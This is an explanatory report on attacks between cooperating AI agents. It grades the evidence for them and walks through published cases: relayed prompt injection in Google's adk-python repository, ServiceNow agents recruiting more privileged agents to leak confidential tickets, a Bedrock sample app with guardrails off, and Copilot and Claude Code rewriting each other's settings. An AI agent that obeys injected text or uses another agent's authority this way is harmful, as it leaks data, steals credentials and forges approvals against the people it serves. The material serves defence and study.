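# Attacks between cooperating AI agents: what has been demonstrated, what is only argued, and what to defend first

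## How AI agents work together and how one can be used against another

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps and can use tools, such as a search engine, a company database or an email account. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose outputs affect one another. Companies build these systems to divide work. For example, one agent might talk to customers while another makes payments. This division creates a security problem that a single agent does not have, because an attacker who influences one agent may be able to act through the others. In an agent-to-agent attack, the harm depends on one agent influencing another in this way.

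### Why an agent may obey a stranger's text

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes an agent by four abilities: it takes in information from its surroundings, keeps track of a task over several turns, plans and carries out a sequence of actions, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents. In practice, a conventional program runs the model in a loop. The program assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has read so far, and the model continues the text. If the continuation contains a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

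Everything about the task therefore reaches the model as one stretch of text, including both the developer's rule that every refund needs an order number and an email from a stranger. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only ever predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens before it. Nothing in that process marks some tokens as commands and others as material to work on. Training can make a model more likely to follow the developer than the stranger, but it can't guarantee that the model will do so.

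Prompt injection exploits the missing barrier. An attacker places text where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The candidate never touches the recruiter's system. Security researchers call this version indirect prompt injection, and it is the version that matters most for agents because they spend much of their time reading documents that other people wrote.

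The title of David C's article refers to SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can train a model to rank instructions above data, mark untrusted passages, or scan for suspicious wording. These measures lower an attacker's chances, but in David C's view they try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none, and he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. A new kind of model could prove that forecast wrong, but defenders choosing controls now have to assume that any agent that reads outsiders' text will sometimes follow instructions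 in it.

The damage an attacker can do through an agent depends on the agent's tools. David C's rule is to picture the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them. A careful engineer can list the possible harmful actions for an agent that works alone, but if it works with other agents, the list must also include whatever they will do at its request.

### Four ways agents affect one another

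*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines such a system by interaction, not by the number of models. Two agents running on the same model qualify if they are separate participants and each can affect the other, but a program that samples one model ten times and keeps the best answer does not qualify. Participants can affect one another through messages, shared memory, delegated authority and joint decisions.

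Suppose an online shop runs its help desk with three agents. A support agent reads tickets, which anyone can submit through a public form. A retrieval agent looks up orders and customer records. A billing agent can issue refunds.

Messages are the most visible channel. The support agent reads a ticket and asks the retrieval agent to find the order. In conventional software, that request would go through a fixed interface with a field for the order number, and the interface would reject anything else. Agents often write to one another in ordinary language instead, which *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) lists among the features that separate modern multi-agent systems from older distributed software. Ordinary language lets an agent handle requests that no programmer foresaw, but it also lets a message carry text written by an outsider. When the support agent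 summarises a ticket, it mixes the customer's claims with its own conclusions, and the retrieval agent sees only a message from the support agent. If part of an injection in the ticket survives the summary, the retrieval agent receives it from a trusted sender.

An attacker's influence can persist in shared memory for days or weeks. Suppose all three agents read and write a case file for each customer. An attacker's ticket leads the support agent to record that a supervisor has pre-approved the customer's refunds. A week later, the billing agent opens the file for a different ticket and finds the note among genuine ones, though the two agents have exchanged no messages. Deleting the original ticket would leave the note in place. Yang and colleagues observe that researchers have studied how this kind of lingering influence spreads much more than how to recover from it.

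The shop does not let the support agent make payments, because that agent reads text from the public. But the support agent can ask the billing agent for a refund. This is delegated authority, and if the billing agent grants such requests without a further check, the support agent can in effect make payments. An audit that lists only each agent's own permissions would not show this. The auditor would also have to check which permissions each agent that reads outside text can use through other agents.

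The shop might require two of the three agents to agree on large refunds. A vote protects the shop only to the extent that the agents make errors independently. The same wording may mislead all three if they run on the same model, and one false note can decide the vote if they all consult the same case file. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents correctly agreed that an email was fraudulent, but both had relied on the Discord identity that the attacker claimed to have compromised. An attacker who controls one of the voting agents can also use it to argue with the others until enough of them change their answer.

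### The confused deputy

Long before language models, security engineers had a name for the billing agent's problem, the "confused deputy". This is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority for a person who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage in the system's billing file, which users had no right to change.

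*Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes how the accident happened. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it write debugging text over the bills. The check worked as designed, but the compiler held one authority from the user and another from the administrator, and nothing tied either to the particular request.

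The billing agent on the help desk is in the same position as the compiler. A stranger's ticket asks for a refund, the support agent turns it into a task, and the billing agent pays because the support agent is entitled to send it tasks. Yang and colleagues trace the same pattern in research on agents that write code and send email, where trusted agents relay outside content and an agent with more privileges acts on it. Each step looks valid on its own, because the shop accepts tickets from anyone, the support agent may pass on requests, and the billing agent may pay refunds. Someone can detect the violation only by tracing the request back to its origin and checking whose authority it carried.

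For ordinary programs, one remedy is to require the user to hand over a right to the file with the request, so that the compiler cannot use the administrator's right by mistake. David C argues that no such remedy will work for a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy", because the model processes the request and the rules about requests as one undivided text. His argument does not rule out checks outside the model. The shop can still put ordinary code between the billing agent and the bank that refuses any refund that does not match a real order on the requesting customer's account.

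### Where an attacker can start

An attack on the help desk also depends on what the attacker controls at the start. Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions an attacker can start from, some much harder to reach than others.

Outside content is the easiest route for an attacker, who needs no account and doesn't have to break into anything. The attacker writes something an agent will read, such as a ticket, web page or document, or runs an external service that the agents consult.

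An attacker with an ordinary user account has authorised access. A registered customer can chat with a shop's support agent, try several wordings and watch the replies, and the shop's software will treat each request as legitimate within the account's limits. On a help desk that takes tickets from the public, a stranger may be able to do almost as much as a customer, but an account still matters wherever the agents look up what its holder is allowed to see or claim.

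An attacker who controls a member agent does not have to rely on an honest agent to relay the right words. The attacker might gain that control by compromising the firm that supplies the retrieval agent or, where a system admits agents from other companies, by enrolling a hostile one. A hostile retrieval agent can return false records, write its own messages and cast its own votes. An injection that succeeds thoroughly enough can give an outsider nearly the same control, at least until the conversation ends or someone cleans the memory.

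Shared infrastructure includes the coordinator that assigns tasks, the router that carries messages, the store that holds the case files and the system that monitors all of them. An attacker who controls the router could alter a message between two honest agents, and one who controls the monitoring system could hide the result.

Attackers who start from the same position can still differ in what they can do. Yang and colleagues point out that two attackers who each hold a member agent may differ in whether they can change shared memory, redirect messages or delegate tasks. They also note that the membership can change while the system runs, for example when agents create further agents. But when a researcher reports a dramatic result, it still helps to ask where the attacker started. A trial that begins with control of the router assumes a break-in that the shop may already have good defences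 against, while one that begins with a ticket assumes only access to the public form.

### The protocols that connect agents

Developers once wrote separate code for each connection between an agent and a database, or between two agents. Two open standards now replace much of that code. One, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic announced in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), connects AI applications to servers that offer tools and data. The shop's retrieval agent could use it to query the order system.

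Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets independent agents find one another, delegate tasks and exchange results, even if different companies built them. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) explains that an agent can publish a card listing its skills, how to reach it and what security it requires, and that the agent receiving a task decides for itself how to complete it. The shop's support agent could use A2A to ask a delivery company's agent to trace a parcel.

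Both standards are well past the experimental stage. The MCP project reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026), though downloads are a loose guide to use because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A, claims support from more than 150 organisations and production use in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. Its *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes, for example, Huawei's phone assistant handing long tasks to agents inside apps. These figures come from the standards' promoters, but they leave little doubt that agents from different companies already exchange work. Some deployments use both standards, passing tool output received over MCP to a coordinator that uses A2A. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) reports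 that checks that hold within each protocol can fail where the two connect.

### Many named attacks, few recorded ones

Catalogues of threats to these systems are long and still growing. Yang and colleagues sort their 197 works into eight recurring paths of attack and describe the direct evidence for two of them as sparse. OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list of ten risks for agents in December 2025. Two of them, insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, bear directly on agent-to-agent attacks. In the post announcing the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write of its entries, "These are not theoretical risks". They name an example case for six of the ten, but not for either of these two. Chu's survey has a similar gap. Chu introduces "three production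 incidents", including the takeover of a whole multi-agent system through a single compromised agent, but then describes each as something that *can* happen, with no victim or date.

The lack of an example in a blog post or an introduction is weak evidence that no attack has happened. Companies have reasons to keep attacks quiet, and Chu's search largely left out vendor advisories, conference talks and the reports of red teams (specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission), which is where a practitioner would look for such cases. Even so, the public record contains few agent-to-agent attacks by hostile parties. The evidence for most of the named attacks is weaker, ranging from laboratory demonstrations down to arguments about how a system's design could fail.

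The shop's security team has to act on both facts. It could spend its first month limiting what the billing agent will pay on another agent's request alone, securing the messages between agents, or checking whether the votes on large refunds are independent. Waiting for recorded losses elsewhere may leave the shop exposed to the attack that would cost it most. But if the team works down the longest list of threats it can find, it may spend that month on attacks that nobody has tried outside a laboratory, while the public form still passes strangers' text to an agent that can ask for refunds.

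## How to grade the evidence for an attack

A vendor's blog, a laboratory paper and an incident notice can describe the same attack in nearly the same words but give very different reasons to worry about it. To compare them, the shop's security team needs to know whether the harm depended on one agent influencing another, and how close anyone has come to causing it on purpose. The team can use a removal test to check for influence, then grade the attack from 1 to 5 on how close the evidence comes to hostile use.

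### The removal test

The test is whether the harm would remain if someone removed the second agent or cut the link to it. Yang and colleagues use this comparison to separate four roles that interaction between agents can play in a security failure. An effect is *inherited* if it stays much the same without the interaction. It is *amplified* if it could still happen without the interaction, but the interaction makes it more likely, more widespread, longer-lasting or more damaging. It is *composition-induced* if it appears only when agents or steps combine. It is *structurally multi-agent* if it concerns something that exists only between agents, such as the independence of their votes.

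Suppose a help desk ticket contains an injection that makes a shop's support agent email its confidential instructions to a stranger. The support agent would send the same email if the team disconnected the shop's other two agents, which handle retrieval and billing, so the effect is inherited from the single agent. The shop still has to fix it, but it is not evidence for agent-to-agent attacks, though someone might report it as an attack on a multi-agent system because the shop runs three agents.

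Now suppose the support agent can hand out £10 vouchers, and a prompt injection in a ticket causes it to give one away. The agent also writes in the shared case file that the customer deserves compensation. The billing agent reads the note and adds a voucher to each of the customer's orders for the next two months. Without the shared file, the shop would have lost only £10. The interaction between the agents amplified the loss, so only the part above £10 counts as agent-to-agent harm.

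The refund fraud described earlier is composition-induced, because no money leaves the shop if the team cuts the link between the support agent and the billing agent. Yang and colleagues point to a laboratory study that isolates this kind of effect well. The study split a harmful instruction into innocent-looking fragments, then tested single fragments as well as the combination.

Attacks on a vote need a different comparison. Suppose an attacker who controls the retrieval agent uses it to talk the support agent into approving a large refund, which gives the attacker two votes out of three. Removing an agent would also remove the vote, leaving nothing to test, so the team has to keep all three voters and change how they interact. For example, it could stop the agents from reading one another's arguments before they vote and see whether the refund still passes.

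The result of the removal test can depend on how the team describes the harm. In the refund fraud, "the support agent obeys a stranger" survives the test and so counts as a single-agent problem, but "the shop pays a stranger" does not. Yang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state what they are protecting and to check that the attack reached it.

Removing an agent is different from merging it with another. If the shop gave one agent all three sets of tools, a stranger's ticket could reach the payment tool directly and the fraud would become easier. The merger shows whether dividing the work made the shop safer, though a critic might conclude from it that this is really a single-agent attack. Yang and colleagues note that the same architecture can raise or lower risk depending on the models, the roles and the property at stake. But defenders who already run three agents learn more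 from cutting the link, because they can guard that link.

Few researchers make either comparison. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is a security evaluation of multi-agent systems. Twenty-one tested attacks that could have had a single-agent counterpart, but only six ran one. The other 15 showed that an attack worked against a group of agents without showing that the group made any difference. Thirty-six works, including some of the 21, tested effects with no meaningful single-agent version. Twelve of these varied the relation between agents in a way that could isolate its effect.

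A reader will therefore often have to apply the test by reasoning from a description of who could do what. The same is true of most real incidents, since a victim can rarely rerun one. Logs help, but a log showing that the support agent messaged the billing agent just before a payment gives only the order of events. The billing agent might have paid anyway. In the audit, 20 evaluations recorded full traces, and Yang and colleagues found only one of these that mapped which events depended on which. If the record doesn't show whether the second agent mattered, the team should enter "unclear" rather than assume it did.

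### Five grades

An attack that passes the removal test gets the highest grade that the evidence supports.

| Grade | Evidence | What it might look like at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argument from design | An engineer points out that the billing agent pays on the support agent's word alone |
| 2 | Laboratory demonstration | Academics build a three-agent help desk and trick it into paying |
| 3 | Researchers' demonstration on a deployed product or a copy of a live configuration | Hired testers get a refund out of a copy of the shop's own system |
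| 4 | Hostile attempt on a live system without confirmed harm | A fraudster sends a ticket written to reach the billing agent, and no loss comes to light |
| 5 | Hostile attack with confirmed harm | The fraudster receives the money and the shop traces the payment back to the ticket |

The scale ranks how close the evidence is to hostile use, not how well the attack works. A fraudster's failed ticket earns a 4 because it shows that someone wants to attack this way and thinks it worth the trouble, though it leaves open whether the attack can succeed. A laboratory attack might succeed on every run and still earn only a 2, because no criminal has shown interest in it. Whoever grades the evidence should therefore record success separately, as "worked", "failed" or "unknown". "Unknown" will be common at grade 4, where a victim may not have noticed the loss. Lower-graded evidence is still worth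 keeping. A failed hostile attempt and a successful laboratory demonstration of the same attack are more worrying together than either is alone, because they show that someone wants to carry out the attack and that it can work.

"Worked" needs a further note on how far the attack got. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of success. In a model compromise, hostile text changes what the model writes. At the shop, the support agent might repeat the attacker's phrase in a reply. In an agent compromise, the text changes the agent's goal, stored state, plan or choice of action, so the support agent might send the billing agent a false refund request. System impact is a harmful or unauthorised change that someone can verify, such as a payment leaving the bank. Researchers may call any of these a successful attack. In one evaluation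 that Baek and colleagues classify, attackers intercepted messages between agents, and the attack counted as a success if the agents changed their answers to a multiple-choice test as instructed. That shows influence over the agents, but no money or data moved.

Incidents with no attacker belong in a separate column. Suppose the support agent apologises to an angry customer, the billing agent takes the apology as an admission of fault and pays compensation, and the pair do this for every complaint over a weekend. The shop has lost money because one agent influenced another, and the removal test would confirm it. But nobody attacked, so the incident doesn't belong on a scale of hostile use. It shows that the channel exists on a live system and can carry a costly mistake, but not whether an attacker could trigger the same mistake at will.

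### How the public catalogues treat evidence

The closest public equivalent to these grades is in ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS lists techniques separately from case studies, and since September 2025 it has given techniques a "maturity" level. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. A technique is Feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting, Demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and Realized if a hostile party has used it in a real incident. In May 2026, MITRE (2026) announced a filter that lets defenders sort the catalogue by maturity.

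Feasible corresponds roughly to grade 2, Demonstrated to grade 3, and Realized to grades 4 and 5 together. The definitions have no level for an attack that someone has only argued is possible, and they do not separate a hostile attempt from a confirmed loss, which the shop would want to know before spending money. A bigger limitation for agent-to-agent attacks is that ATLAS assigns maturity to a technique as a whole. A technique that a criminal had used against one chatbot working alone would qualify as Realized. A reader could easily mistake that label for evidence about groups of agents, so the removal test still has to come first.

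OWASP's announcement of its list of risks for agents has no comparable scale. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that forged messages between agents "misdirected entire clusters", but they name no case. For memory poisoning they cite an attack on Gemini's memory, and for rogue agents the "Replit meltdown", which they present as an agent acting on its own, not as an attack. The definition of insecure inter-agent communication in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a weakness, that unprotected messages between agents allow forgery, which supports grade 1. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write as if such forgery has already caused harm, but that doesn't raise the grade without a victim, a date or a test that someone else could examine.

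The list may have better evidence behind it. Aikido, a security company, writes that OWASP based it on incidents in real systems, and that OWASP's incident tracker includes confirmed cases of data theft through agents, remote code execution and memory poisoning. All of these can happen to an agent working alone, so each entry would have to pass the removal test before it counted as an agent-to-agent attack. The list is still useful for checking that the shop has not overlooked a type of risk, but it is a poor guide to which type is most likely.

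### What systematic reviews have found

Yang and colleagues divide their 197 works into 115 that had passed peer review or gathered at least ten citations by a fixed date, and 82 that are newer or less established. They base their main conclusions on the 115. For six of their eight attack paths, they cite between 7 and 13 of these stronger works as representative evidence. Evidence is sparse for the other two, which are steering an agent away from its goal and interfering with shared resources.

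They cite only one direct study of attacks on shared resources, in which agents spread a blocking behaviour to one another until the system stopped working. Evidence for goal steering is also thin, even though it is among the most common settings in the 44 evaluations they audited, probably because of their standard of proof. To show goal steering, a researcher must say what the agent was authorised to pursue, and then show that other agents pushed it past that limit. Many experiments show only that an agent changed its answer or became less accurate after talking to others, which can happen in any useful discussion. The thin evidence therefore partly reflects how researchers designed their tests, and does not show that goal steering is difficult.

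Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed attacks on AI agents of every kind. Their paper has the same title, *Agents of Chaos*, as the one about the two agents and the fraudulent email, but is a different work. They extracted 284 distinct attacks from 98 sources and classed 18 of them (6.3%), from 12 papers, as multi-agent. An attack qualified only if it depended centrally on interaction between agents, so merely taking place in a system with several agents was not enough. This criterion is close to a removal test, although the reviewers applied it by reading rather than by experiment.

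Truong-Le and colleagues warn that their counts reflect what researchers have written about, not what happens in deployed systems, so the 6.3% doesn't show that agent-to-agent attacks are rare. The share also depends on where they looked. They assigned only eight of the 186 candidate sources they screened to their search on multi-agent attacks, and kept four of those. Yang and colleagues searched specifically for multi-agent security and ended up with 197 works, including works on defence and evaluation as well as attacks.

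The number 18 is also approximate. Two members of the team independently listed the attacks in the sources before they agreed on a final set. One found 280 and the other 251, but only 164 of the 367 different attacks they found appeared on both lists. Much of the disagreement was about where one attack ends and another begins. They chose the same class for 79% of the attacks that both had found and classified. Another team using the same sources could reasonably arrive at 12 or 25, so conclusions should depend little on the exact number.

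It would be more useful for a defender to know how many of the 18 anyone has seen outside a laboratory. The reviewers recorded the setting and strength of the evidence for each attack, and they say their collection mixes attacks seen in the wild with sandbox tests and theoretical descriptions. Their appendix defines these categories, but the paper does not break the results down by class of attack, so the 18 could fall almost anywhere on the five-grade scale.

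Baek and colleagues looked at a smaller set of experiments in more detail. They reviewed 66 studies, grouped the threats into 32 families, then selected 22 studies that had carried out an attack on an agent and released some code, prompts, data or test scripts. Other researchers can inspect the released material, but Baek and colleagues did not rerun the experiments, and they caution that a release may be incomplete or depend on a commercial model that has since changed. Sixteen of the 22 studies tested agents working alone and six tested groups. Seven of the 22 tested a defence. Baek and colleagues also examined 11 benchmarks for agent security, ten of which covered only single agents.

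All six studies of agent groups belong at grade 2. Baek and colleagues list their targets as debate set-ups, test suites and open-source frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT, none of which is a company's live product. One of the single-agent studies, from 2023, had already attacked Bing Chat and Copilot. The selection leaves out any study that released nothing, which probably excludes some tests on commercial systems whose owners wanted to keep the details private. Even so, the strongest public experiments on agent-to-agent attacks appear to resemble real use less closely than those on single agents.

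Adding the three reviews together would count some studies more than once, because the reviews draw on overlapping literature. For example, Yang's and Truong-Le's teams both cite the study of split instructions.

### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is probably to count a single-agent injection as a multi-agent attack, because so many products now contain several agents. Truong-Le and colleagues put 70 attacks in a class for tools and MCP, where an attacker might, for example, hide an instruction in a tool's description. In a system of five agents, one could obey that instruction without any agent influencing another. Counting every such case as multi-agent would raise the total well above 18. A shop that made this mistake might pay to authenticate the messages between its agents when the data was leaving through the support agent's own email account.

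Laboratory success rates can also be hard to compare. Thirteen of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited calculated an "attack success rate", but the term covered different events. Some researchers count each message, some each agent and some each complete run. If every hostile message has an independent 5% chance of working and a run contains 20 of them, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One researcher could therefore report 5% and another 64% for the same attack on the same system.

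Even a well-defined rate is not the probability that the shop will suffer the attack. The number of successful attacks it should expect in a year is roughly:

attempts × share that reach the agents × success rate × share that other controls miss

Laboratory tests normally measure only the success rate. As an invented example, suppose that rate is 60%, half of all attempts reach the agents, and the shop's other controls miss one in ten. With two attempts a year, the shop should expect 0.06 successes a year, or about one every 17 years. If a fraudster automates the attack and sends 2,000 tickets, the shop should expect 60. A high laboratory rate can therefore go with a small risk when attempts are rare, and even a low rate can mean a large risk when an attacker can easily make many attempts.

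The test conditions may also differ from the shop's. In 42 of the 44 evaluations, the same agents took part from start to finish, and in the other two a single administrator controlled any new ones. Those results are weak evidence about a help desk that consults a delivery company's agent for the first time. A change in the attack can also reverse a finding. Baek and colleagues compare two studies of agents connected in a chain, where each passes its work to the next. Chains were especially vulnerable when an attacker altered messages in transit, but they were among the safer arrangements when the attacker tried to extract private data. A team that read only one of the studies could draw the wrong conclusion about how to connect its agents.

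Discoverers often say that their attack is the first of its kind, but the claim is hard to check. Truong-Le and colleagues found researchers using overlapping names for similar attacks, including "poisoning", "backdoor", "trojan" and "malicious skill", so a search under one name can miss earlier work under another. Attacks that victims keep quiet about leave no record to search. However, the shop's decision seldom depends on who was first. The shop learns more about its own exposure from a second demonstration by an unconnected team on a different product than from knowing who was first. The shop's team can write "first according to the discoverer" beside the date and base the grade on what the attacker did, to which system, and with what result.

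## Using one agent to reach another with more authority

A prompt injection gives an attacker only the powers of the agent that obeys it. If the agent that reads outsiders' text has no dangerous tools, the attacker has to reach one that does. In a relayed injection, the first agent passes the injection to a second agent as an ordinary message or task. Researchers have made this work on software from Google and ServiceNow, and laboratory teams have measured how often it succeeds.

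### How a message gains authority on the way

The refund fraud on the shop's help desk is a relayed injection. When the support agent turns the stranger's ticket into a task for the billing agent, the request loses its provenance, the record of where an instruction came from and whose authority it carries.

The handoff helps the attacker in two ways. The support agent may reword the request and drop the odd phrasing that made the ticket look suspicious. And once the request no longer shows that a stranger started it, the billing agent has no basis for trusting it less than a request from the shop's staff. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that information about a request's source was lost in the same way in six coding assistants running recent models. When one agent handed work to another, the second agent treated text from a file as a user's request and carried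 out harmful tasks that an agent reading the file directly would usually have refused.

The second agent can therefore have "more authority" in two senses. It may have tools that the first agent lacks, as in the shop. Or both agents may have the same tools, but the second gives the text more weight because of who appears to have sent it.

### Google's adk-python repository

Google's Agent Development Kit is software for building agents. Google keeps the Python version in a public GitHub repository, google/adk-python, where in 2026 it was running agents to help the maintainers, who decide what goes into the code. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue to report a problem or a pull request to propose a change. One group of agents sorted these automatically. A second, more powerful group was meant to work only on a maintainer's command.

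In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) says an outsider could use the first group to give commands to the second. Dan Lisichkin works for Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI systems.

The agent that sorted pull requests could only read, label and comment on them. But it posted its comments through an ordinary user account, adk-bot, which Google had made a collaborator. Maintainers started the privileged agent by naming it in a comment, and the software that launched it checked whether the comment's author had a trusted status. A comment from adk-bot passed this check even if a stranger's text had prompted it. The operating system in Hardy's story of the compiler similarly checked the compiler's permissions but not those of the user directing it.

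Lisichkin tested the handoff in a copy of Google's set-up, with one of his own accounts in place of adk-bot. The sorting agent ignored his first attempts, and he had to rewrite the injection before the agent would post the comment he wanted. That comment started the privileged agent. He doesn't say how often the rewritten version worked. Another researcher had already made the sorting agent on Google's real repository post a chosen marker phrase. That is evidence from the live system that outsiders could inject the sorting agent, but the evidence that they could reach the privileged agent comes from the copy.

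Lisichkin could use the privileged agent to run commands and take the temporary access token that GitHub had issued for the job. The token let him edit other people's comments, submit reviews and change labels, but not change the code. With those permissions, an attacker could forge a record of approval by proposing malicious code, altering a maintainer's comment so that it seemed to request an automated review, and then posting a review that approved the code. Lisichkin staged such a forgery in his own project. For the attack to succeed, a maintainer would still have had to believe the forgery and merge the code.

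For that reason, Google paid no reward for the report. Its panel does not pay for attacks on the software supply chain that depend on deceiving someone. Google did credit Lisichkin publicly and harden the repository. It also told him that other internal processes would have stopped an attacker who did not deceive anyone further. This is Google's own assessment, but Lisichkin largely agrees, writing that its existing safeguards, including human review, kept the flaws from compromising the repository.

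### A second workflow with credentials

Soon after Lisichkin's first discovery, Google added two more automated jobs to the repository. They had the same weakness, and exploiting it could do more harm. One job analysed new issues and posted its analysis through adk-bot. The other wrote code to fix an issue when an owner, member or collaborator requested it in a comment. An injection in a public issue could make the first agent post a comment requesting a fix, and adk-bot's status would again satisfy the check.

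The agent that wrote fixes had a filter on the commands it could run, but Lisichkin found that the filter did not contain the agent and that he could run his own code. The job held three credentials: adk-bot's long-lived access token, a Google API key and a key to a Google Cloud service account. Lisichkin recorded a video of the whole chain, from an injection in an issue to the bot's token arriving on a server he controlled. The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) reports that the publication asked Pillar where this demonstration ran and which credentials it reached. Pillar had not replied when the article appeared.

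The public record does not show how much access the credentials would have given an attacker. Lisichkin could not tell whether the bot's token allowed changes to the main code. Google told him that the Cloud account had access to Vertex AI, its platform for building and running AI models, in a project set aside for managing GitHub. Google also said that code had to pass a further internal import and review before it reached its codebase.

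Lisichkin reported the second flaw on 5 June 2026. A Google patch dated 9 June deleted the two workflows and a third that analysed pull requests. Google's panel had not decided on a reward for this report when he published in August. The Hacker News describes only attacks that the researchers controlled, although its headline refers to a malicious issue. The flaw was in the repository's automation, so developers who had downloaded the kit did not receive a compromised package. Pillar advises other repositories to give each agent its own identity and to require a trigger that injected text can't forge.

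By the removal test, the attack in the first report clearly needed the privileged agent, because without it an injection could have produced only comments and labels. The second report is less clear. The job that analysed issues ran the same agent program and held the same three credentials as the job that wrote fixes, so an attacker who could run commands in the analysis job might have stolen the credentials without involving a second agent. Getting past the maintainers' check, however, required both agents.

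An attack that fails the removal test can still be severe. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes an attack that began with an injection in a public GitHub issue and ended with editor access to a whole Google Cloud project, apparently through a single agent. Anyone who runs a similar repository should treat that as urgent, but it isn't evidence of what one agent can do to another.

Anyone who counts incident-database entries as hostile attacks would wrongly include the adk-python case, which was a demonstration by researchers. *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public monitor, labels the case an "AI Incident" rather than a hazard, on the grounds that researchers had demonstrated the harm.

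### ServiceNow's agents that recruit one another

ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to run help desks and manage internal records, so its case is similar to the shop's. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and share a task even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. By default, agents that a customer publishes to the same channel join one team, and each can discover the others. In 2025, Aaron Costello, then head of software security research at the security company AppOmni, found that an attacker could use this feature to reach agents with more powerful tools.

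Costello set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents for an administrator, one that read and categorised tickets and another that could read, create and update records. He then created a user who could submit tickets but not read anyone else's, and submitted a ticket containing a prompt injection from that account. When the administrator ran the first agent on the ticket, it invoked the second, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

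The ordinary access rules stopped the attacker from opening the confidential ticket directly. They did not prevent the copying, because Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of the person who started the conversation. Here that person was the administrator, so the injected request ran with the administrator's privileges instead of the attacker's. In other tests, Costello made the agents give a malicious user the administrator role and email record contents to an outside address.

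The attacker has to wait, because the injection does nothing until a user with enough privileges runs an agent on the poisoned ticket. Costello notes that the attack also works only if the agents' tools can act without a person's approval. Both conditions are easy to meet on a busy help desk, since the first agent's job is to read tickets and many customers probably bought agents so that staff wouldn't have to approve each step.

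ServiceNow's security team confirmed to Costello that the agents' behaviour was intended. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that the company stood by that position and had updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. This reply is consistent with the finding, and it makes customers responsible for deciding which agents may recruit which others. A customer who kept the default settings and expected a security patch would have stayed exposed.

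AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of attack, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But Costello describes the settings and the two agents in enough detail for any ServiceNow customer to check the claim. The case also passes the removal test, because the first agent could read and summarise tickets but had no tool for updating records. Without the second agent, the confidential text would not have reached the attacker's ticket.

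### Amazon Bedrock, with the defences off

*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attacks on a sample application built with Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. The application, which Amazon publishes for training, advises on energy use. Its supervisor agent divides the work among three specialised collaborators. The researchers ran it in their own Amazon accounts with its default prompts, and switched off Bedrock's guardrails and its early checks on user input. They assumed that the attacker was a legitimate user of the application's chatbot.

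The researchers first worked out how the application routed messages and what its collaborators did. They could then get the supervisor to pass an instruction unaltered to a collaborator they chose. Collaborators described their own instructions and tools, and the one responsible for solar panels opened a false support ticket requesting a refund and free credits. Real users' requests normally take the same route, so the boundary was weaker than in the other two cases. The attacker misused a tool that the application was supposed to use on customers' behalf.

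Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. When the researchers turned on Bedrock's built-in guardrail against prompt attacks, it stopped every attack they had demonstrated, so customers who have left it off should turn it on. The result is weaker evidence that the guardrail would stop new attacks. Unit 42 does not report rewriting its attacks to get past the guardrail, which a determined attacker would try, and ServiceNow's equivalent protection was on when Costello's injection succeeded.

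### Coding agents that rewrite one another's settings

One agent can also give another more power without sending it a message. Many developers run two coding agents on the same project, for example to have one check the other's work. Each agent's permissions depend partly on settings files, and some of these files are in the project folder, where both agents can write.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, demonstrated this kind of attack in September 2025 with GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code. As he describes in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a prompt injection made Copilot add a malicious tool server to Claude Code's settings. The next time the developer used Claude Code, it loaded the new settings and ran the attacker's code. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings. Rehberger reported the attack to Microsoft, GitHub's owner, which did not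 consider it severe enough to fix immediately but said it might improve its protections.

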